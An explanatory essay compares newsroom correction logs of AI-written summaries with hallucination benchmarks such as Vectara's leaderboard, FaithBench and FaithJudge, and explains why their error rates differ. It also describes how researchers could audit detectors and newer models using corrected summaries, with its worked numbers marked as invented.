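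Other rare errors, such as reversing the meaning of an article, have no such marker in the punctuation. Auditors could use a detector, a program that judges faithfulness automatically, to pick out suspicious summaries, but they would also have to check some of the others. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of the 15,200 summaries. The auditors read all of those and find eight reversals, then read a random 1,000 of the remaining 14,200 and find one more. That one represents about 14 among the unflagged summaries, so the estimated total is 22. If they had read only the flagged summaries, they would have reported eight. The estimate of 14 is very uncertain because it comes from a single case, so auditors with spare time should read more of the unflagged summaries.

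## Comparing correction data with faithfulness benchmarks

Many faithfulness benchmarks score summaries with the same detectors that help auditors decide which summaries to read. Automatic scoring makes it practical to test dozens of models on thousands of texts, but the resulting error rates are much higher than those in a correction log. In late 2025, several leading models had error rates above 10 percent on a well-known benchmark. Earlier that year, Bloomberg had corrected about 0.05 percent of its AI summaries, assuming it published 1,000 a day. Both figures can be right, because a benchmark counts flaws in a model's raw output, while a correction log counts only the few that led an editor to act.

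### How Vectara's leaderboard produces a rate

Vectara is a company that sells AI tools to businesses. Since 2023 it has run a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how often their summaries depart from the source text. Each model goes through the same steps:

1. The model receives a text and a prompt asking for a concise, factual summary no longer than a fifth of the original.
2. Vectara's detector, HHEM, compares the summary with the text and gives it a score between 0 and 1.
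3. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
4. The model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that scored below 0.5.

If 750 of a model's 7,500 summaries score below 0.5, its rate is 10 percent, regardless of how many errors each summary contains or how serious they are. The prompt also lets a model decline to summarize a text, and the rate excludes those cases. Vectara publishes the share of texts each model summarized, since a model could otherwise improve its rate by declining the difficult ones.

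The prompt's instruction "Do not infer" is stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness, which allows reasonable inferences. Vectara keeps some details of HHEM's training confidential, so it's hard to know how strictly the detector applies that rule.

The first version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used about 1,000 texts. They came from sources such as BBC News, CNN, the Daily Mail and Wikipedia, and half had fewer than about 217 words (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). By August 2025 the best models had hallucination rates of 0.6 to 0.8 percent, according to a copy of the leaderboard. That is a difference of two summaries in 1,000, so the ranking at the top meant very little.

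In late 2025 Vectara replaced the texts with more than 7,700 new ones. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 English words, and about half are complex. Vectara gives a personal article about panic attacks as an example of an easy text, and a technical manual on which pins control how a device starts up as an example of a hard one.

The lowest rate on the new texts was 3.3 percent, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10 percent, and the then newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the launch table doesn't show which model a newsroom should use now.

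Vectara's switch to harder texts probably explains much of the rise from under 1 percent to 3.3 percent, since it found higher rates for longer texts and for complex ones. Vectara also changed the prompt, and the new leaderboard uses a commercial version of the HHEM detector where the old one used a free version. The rise therefore doesn't mean that models got worse, because the benchmark's error rate depends on the texts, prompt and detector as well as the model.

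Vectara also has a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement ends by recommending its own tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, and high rates make those tools look more necessary. That is a reason for caution, though Vectara's researchers have published results in which their own detectors did badly. A bigger problem is that the leaderboard's texts aren't public. This makes it harder for developers to train models on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a summary that HHEM flagged was really unfaithful.

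### How accurate the detectors are

FaithBench tests the detectors as well as the models. Bao and colleagues, most of them at Vectara, took 75 articles from the old leaderboard and collected summaries of each from ten models, 750 in all. Eleven people, most of them specialists in the subject, marked the unfaithful passages and gave each one of these labels:

- **Unwanted:** the article contradicts the passage, or the passage adds something that is neither in the article nor true.
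- **Benign:** the passage isn't in the article, but it is true or sensible and a reader would accept it.
- **Questionable:** people could reasonably disagree about whether the passage is unfaithful.

A model's ranking depends on which labels are counted. When Bao and colleagues counted only summaries with unwanted content, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third-best of the ten models, with 48 percent of its summaries affected. When they also counted questionable and benign content, its rate rose to 83 percent and it dropped to seventh. The narrower count is closer to a correction log, because newspapers don't correct true statements.

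Those percentages are so high because Bao and colleagues chose articles with summaries that five popular detectors had disagreed about. They saw little value in paying people to label errors that software already catches. On these hard cases, most of the detectors had a balanced accuracy near 50 percent, and the best reached 62 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries that a detector flags and the share of good ones that it passes. A detector that flagged every summary or none would score 50 percent.

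For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70 percent of the mistakes were unwanted content that the detector classified as faithful. The specialists also found the work difficult, and before they discussed their disagreements, they agreed on some batches no more often than expected by chance.

Tamber and colleagues improved on these results with a method called FaithJudge. Before an AI model judges a summary, FaithJudge gives it other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. If three earlier summaries of a story all confused the same two men, the marked errors direct the model to check those names in the fourth.

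In the FaithBench test, the judge saw the other nine labelled summaries of each article. The best version flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted content and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{322}{396}+\frac{176}{203}\right)\approx 84\%$$

The best earlier method scored 68.8 percent on the same cases. That figure is the right comparison, rather than the 62 percent from the original study, because Tamber and colleagues left out the benign and questionable summaries. FaithJudge had trouble with those, flagging 34 of the 84 benign ones.

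FaithJudge's ranking of the models was also closer to the human ranking. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the human labels, compared with 16 for the old leaderboard. But people have to label summaries of an article before FaithJudge can judge new ones, so a newsroom that publishes a summary a minute after the article has no labelled examples to use.

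### Which errors a customer would notice

Neither FaithBench's labels nor HHEM's score measures how much harm an error does. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, estimated this harm for an AI product outside news. The travel site trivago, where Mahamood works, uses a language model to turn hotel descriptions and reviews into short "highlights", such as a nearby shopping centre. An incorrect highlight might say that a hotel in Dubai has a view of the Hudson River.

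The researchers paid 124 people to mark errors in the highlights, then had the company's experts review 60 of the marked passages. The experts found no error in 32 of them. Of the 28 real errors, they judged that 13 were unlikely to cause complaints, 13 might cause complaints, and two were likely to lead to a demand for compensation or seriously damage the company's reputation.

A little over half of the real errors might have led a customer to complain, though this is a staff estimate and not a count of complaints. A traveller who has paid for a river view also has more reason to complain than somebody who misread a tariff date. The reviewed passages apparently included equal numbers of each type of error, so the proportions may not hold for highlights in general. A newsroom study could still copy the method by asking editors, before they see the log, which errors they expect readers to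 report.

The study also shows that cheap labels can be unreliable. Only 24 percent of the paid annotators passed checks that included obvious errors like the Hudson view. Of the AI judges, GPT-4o marked far too many supposed errors, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few but was usually right about those.

A much simpler measure, the share of a highlight's words that also appeared in the hotel's description, correlated with people's judgements of whether the highlight contained an error almost as strongly as the best trained program did (0.63 versus 0.67). Word overlap would work less well for newsroom errors, because a summary with "June 11" in place of "June 1" shares almost every word with the article.

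### What a benchmark and a correction log count

The table compares Vectara's current leaderboard with a typical newsroom log.

| | Vectara's leaderboard | Newsroom's correction log |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | A summary that scores below 0.5 | A summary that an editor corrected or withdrew |
| Texts | Selected, with about half of them complex | Whatever the newsroom published |
| Severity | Ignored | Trivial errors rarely get a notice |
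| Human editing | None | Often some before publication |
| Model | Named | Seldom disclosed |

Bloomberg's correction data and Vectara's leaderboard both count whole summaries, but of different lengths. If each sentence has a 1 percent chance of being unfaithful, and errors occur independently, about 3 percent of three-sentence summaries contain an error, compared with 18 percent of 20-sentence ones. Vectara allows summaries up to a fifth of the original's length, which is 200 words for a 1,000-word text and much more for the longest texts. Bloomberg's summaries were always three bullet points. A model could therefore have a far higher rate on the leaderboard than at Bloomberg even if its error rate per sentence were the same.

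The leaderboard also includes complex texts, such as chip manuals, that few newspapers would summarize, and these push its rate above what a newsroom would see. But some newsroom tasks are harder than anything on the leaderboard. McClatchy's tool can combine several stories, while Vectara supplies one text at a time. *From Single to Multi*, a study of multi-document summaries, found that on average up to 75 percent of a summary's content was hallucinated. That figure isn't directly comparable with Vectara's, because the models were old and many of the errors were failures to follow the instructions or statements too general to be useful. Still, it is a good reason not to use a single-document benchmark to predict how often an evening roundup will be wrong.

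A log is of limited use for choosing a model, as the last row of the table shows. Even if a newsroom names its model, what appears in the log also depends on the newsroom's prompt and editors. A benchmark can compare two models on the same texts, which a newsroom that uses only one of them can't do.

### How 10 percent and 0.05 percent can both be right

Suppose Bloomberg published 73,000 summaries in its first ten weeks, using a model with a 10 percent error rate on a faithfulness benchmark. The fractions in the next table are invented.

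| Stage | Share remaining | Summaries left |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's rate, applied to 73,000 summaries | 10% | 7,300 |
| Errors left once the texts are ordinary news and the summaries short | One third | 2,433 |
| Errors that an editor would agree were errors | Half | 1,217 |
| Errors that got past the editors before publication | Three fifths | 730 |
| Errors that led to a correction researchers found | One twentieth | About 36 |

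Multiplying the shares gives

$$0.10\times\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{3}{5}\times\frac{1}{20}=0.0005$$

or 0.05 percent. None of the fractions is extreme, yet together they make the correction rate 200 times smaller than the benchmark rate.

The fractions were picked to match Bloomberg's count, so the table shows only that the two rates are compatible. Many other combinations would fit. For example, if editors had caught nothing before publication and 3 percent of the 1,217 errors had led to a correction, the log would also have had about 36 entries, but readers would have seen two thirds more faulty summaries.

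A critic who multiplies a publisher's output by a benchmark rate and announces thousands of published errors is therefore ignoring most of the table, and a publisher that cites its few corrections as proof that the benchmark rate is too high is ignoring the same rows. The way to find out how many errors remained at the fourth stage is to audit published summaries.

### Which newsroom errors a benchmark would catch

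Vectara's headline rates don't separate types of error, so they can't be compared with the categories in a newsroom dataset. Other studies allow a rough comparison between contradictions and unsupported additions. In the hotel study, annotators found that 20 percent of highlights included content the description didn't mention and 7 percent included content it contradicted. In Xia and colleagues' audit of AI browsers, there were about six sentences that the judge couldn't confirm or rule out for every contradiction. By contrast, most newsroom errors that journalists have described look like contradictions.

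One would expect this if readers and editors mostly overlook additions. But more than half of the reviewed hotel annotations were mistaken, and some of the browsers' unconfirmed sentences came from other material on the same web page, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Individual cases are easier to judge. A faithfulness benchmark is well suited to detecting some of the errors newsrooms have made but would miss others.

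| Error | Would a benchmark like Vectara's catch it? |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg's summary gave the wrong time for a tariff | Probably, if the article gave the right one |
| Bloomberg's summary reportedly put the Canada tariffs in 2024 | Only if the supplied text included the year |
| The Sacramento Bee's rewrite merged different women's accounts | Perhaps, though a plausible "she" is easy to miss |
| The Bee's roundups mixed up weekdays | Not if each test uses only one story |
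| Berlingske's tool ran without its article | No, because the benchmark always supplies a text |
| A reporter pasted a fair paraphrase between quotation marks | No, because the reporter added them later |
| A summary repeated a mistake in the article | No, because the summary is faithful |
| The article changed after the tool had summarized it | No, because the benchmark's texts don't change |

False quotations show the gap most clearly. A detector should pass "We can no longer afford the library" as a paraphrase of Martin Dale's remarks to Eastmere council. If the AI tool puts quotation marks around the paraphrase, the detector may still pass it, because it compares meanings and the meaning is the same. A benchmark for newsrooms should therefore have a separate rule that any words in quotation marks must match the source exactly.

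*From Single to Multi* reports a test similar to the Berlingske failure, in which researchers asked models to summarize what a set of texts said about a topic the texts didn't cover. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway 44 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 79 percent. Vectara's prompt gives models a fixed sentence to use when a text is missing or unreadable, and a newsroom could sensibly add one to its own prompt.

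A faithfulness score also doesn't measure what a summary leaves out. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a program that copied the article would never hallucinate. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores completeness separately, as the share of an article's key facts that the summary includes. Its test covers news as well as reports, medical papers and conversations. For news, the possible key facts include counterarguments and official statements.

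On the English texts, GPT-4o scored 86 percent for faithfulness and 50 percent for completeness. Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, was slightly more faithful at 87 percent but included 37 percent of the key facts. A newsroom that chose between them on faithfulness alone would have picked Gemma 2, even though it left out more. A low completeness score isn't necessarily a fault, though, because a short summary can't include everything.

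The reporter's mistake in the table needs a different remedy because comparing the summary with the article can't reveal it. Xie and Ni's correction system also looks for evidence in Wikipedia and on the open web. Such a system might find that the Mill Lane library will shut on July 1, not June 1 as the article says. That would be useful to an editor, but it wouldn't measure the summary's faithfulness to the article.

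### Running detectors on corrected summaries

The most direct way to connect correction logs with benchmarks would be to run hallucination detectors on the summaries that newsrooms corrected, but nobody seems to have published such a test. A detector's benchmark score is a poor substitute. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) found that their own detector had an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1 on the summaries in a general benchmark, but only 0.52 on biomedical claims. News is closer to the general benchmark than biomedical research is, but real newsroom errors may not closely resemble those in a benchmark.

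The test needs the original wording of each corrected summary and the article as it stood when the AI tool processed it. The article must not include any correction notice, because the detector could find the error described there. The test should also exclude cases in which the article contained the same mistake, because a good detector should pass those summaries.

Suppose a researcher starts with 50 corrected summaries. The researcher drops four because the article was also wrong and six because the original texts haven't survived, which leaves 40. The researcher then adds 400 randomly chosen summaries that the same newsrooms published in the same months and never corrected. The detector flags 28 of the 40 corrected summaries, or 70 percent, and 32 of the 400 uncorrected ones, or 8 percent.

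Some of the 32 may be real errors, since most errors never lead to a correction. Suppose two people compare the 32 with their articles and find that 12 are unfaithful. The other 20 are then false alarms, about 5 percent of the good summaries. The same two people should also check a random sample of the summaries that the detector passed.

The 70 percent figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of about 55 to 82 percent. It also depends heavily on the mix of errors, which the researcher can see by splitting the 40 cases by error type.

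| Kind of error | Corrected summaries | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time, place or amount | 20 | 17 |
| Wrong person or thing | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong action or relation | 6 | 3 |
| Not in the article | 2 | 2 |
| Altered quotation | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 28 |

This detector is good at catching errors in dates but useless for quotations. It caught both unsupported additions, but two cases are far too few to judge how well it detects what may be the most common error in published summaries. An audit would have to supply more cases. Like human raters, the detector may also do worse on errors that nobody reported.

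A second run can use the corrected summaries. Where an editor changed only the wrong fact, the two versions are nearly identical, and the detector should flag the original and pass the corrected version. Xie and Ni tested their system on SummEdits, a benchmark with similar pairs, but its errors come from small artificial edits. Newsroom corrections would provide pairs with errors that an AI tool made in ordinary use.

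The results also make it possible to adjust a rate that comes from a detector. If $s$ is the share of faulty summaries that it flags, $a$ the share of good ones that it flags by mistake, and $r$ the true error rate, then the share of all summaries it flags is

$$f=rs+(1-r)a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

With $s=0.70$ and $a=0.05$, the detector would flag 5.65 percent of summaries in a newsroom whose true error rate was 1 percent. Out of 10,000 summaries, it would flag 70 of the 100 faulty ones and 495 good ones, so only about one flagged summary in eight would be faulty. Reading 565 summaries to find 70 errors may still be worthwhile for an editor, since the alternative is reading all 10,000, but 5.65 percent would greatly overstate the error rate.

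These values of $s$ and $a$ shouldn't be applied to Vectara's leaderboard, because they describe one invented detector on one set of news summaries. Real values from newsroom tests might not carry over either. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's flagged share of 3.3 percent, the formula with the invented values would give a negative error rate, which is impossible. HHEM must raise fewer false alarms on that model's summaries than the invented detector's rate implies, because its false alarms can't exceed the 3.3 percent of summaries it flags.

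### Giving current models the same articles

A researcher can also use the same 40 articles to test whether newer models still make the errors that newsrooms had to correct. The researcher asks a current model to summarize each article five times, and people check the 200 summaries. If six of them, or 3 percent, contain an error, this does not show that the error rate has fallen from 100 percent to 3 percent, because the articles were selected for having original summaries that were wrong.

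Most of that drop could come from how the articles were chosen. They are in the test because a model failed on them once, and some of those failures happened by chance. The original model might get most of them right on a second try. A fair comparison needs that model, or another from the same period if the newsroom never named it, to summarize the articles again. If the older model makes errors in 24 of its 200 summaries, the error rate has fallen from 12 percent to 3 percent. That improvement is less certain than it looks, because most of the 24 errors could come from three or four confusing articles.

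The selection of articles is also biased against finding new weaknesses. A newer model may avoid the old errors but make different ones, perhaps on articles that the old model handled well. Both models should therefore summarize a random set of articles whose original summaries needed no correction.

A model can also get a detail right from its training data instead of the article. For example, if it was trained after the spring of 2025, its training data may include many reports of when the tariffs began. One remedy is to use only articles published after the model's training ended. Another is to change a detail in the article, such as moving the Eastmere library's closure from June 1 to June 8, and check whether the summary gives the new date. If it still gives June 1, the model is relying on something other than the article.

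Human checkers are preferable if the budget allows. Otherwise, these articles suit a method like FaithJudge unusually well, because each already has one summary with a known error that can be given to the judge as an example. Tamber and colleagues found that the judge caught more errors when given more labelled examples, so one example won't help as much as nine. That example could also bias the judge towards the old mistake and away from new ones.

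If the newer model does better on both sets of articles, that is good evidence that it summarizes this kind of news more faithfully. But the newsroom's corrections may not fall by the same proportion, because editors may already catch the errors that the new model avoids, and they may check less carefully once they trust it.
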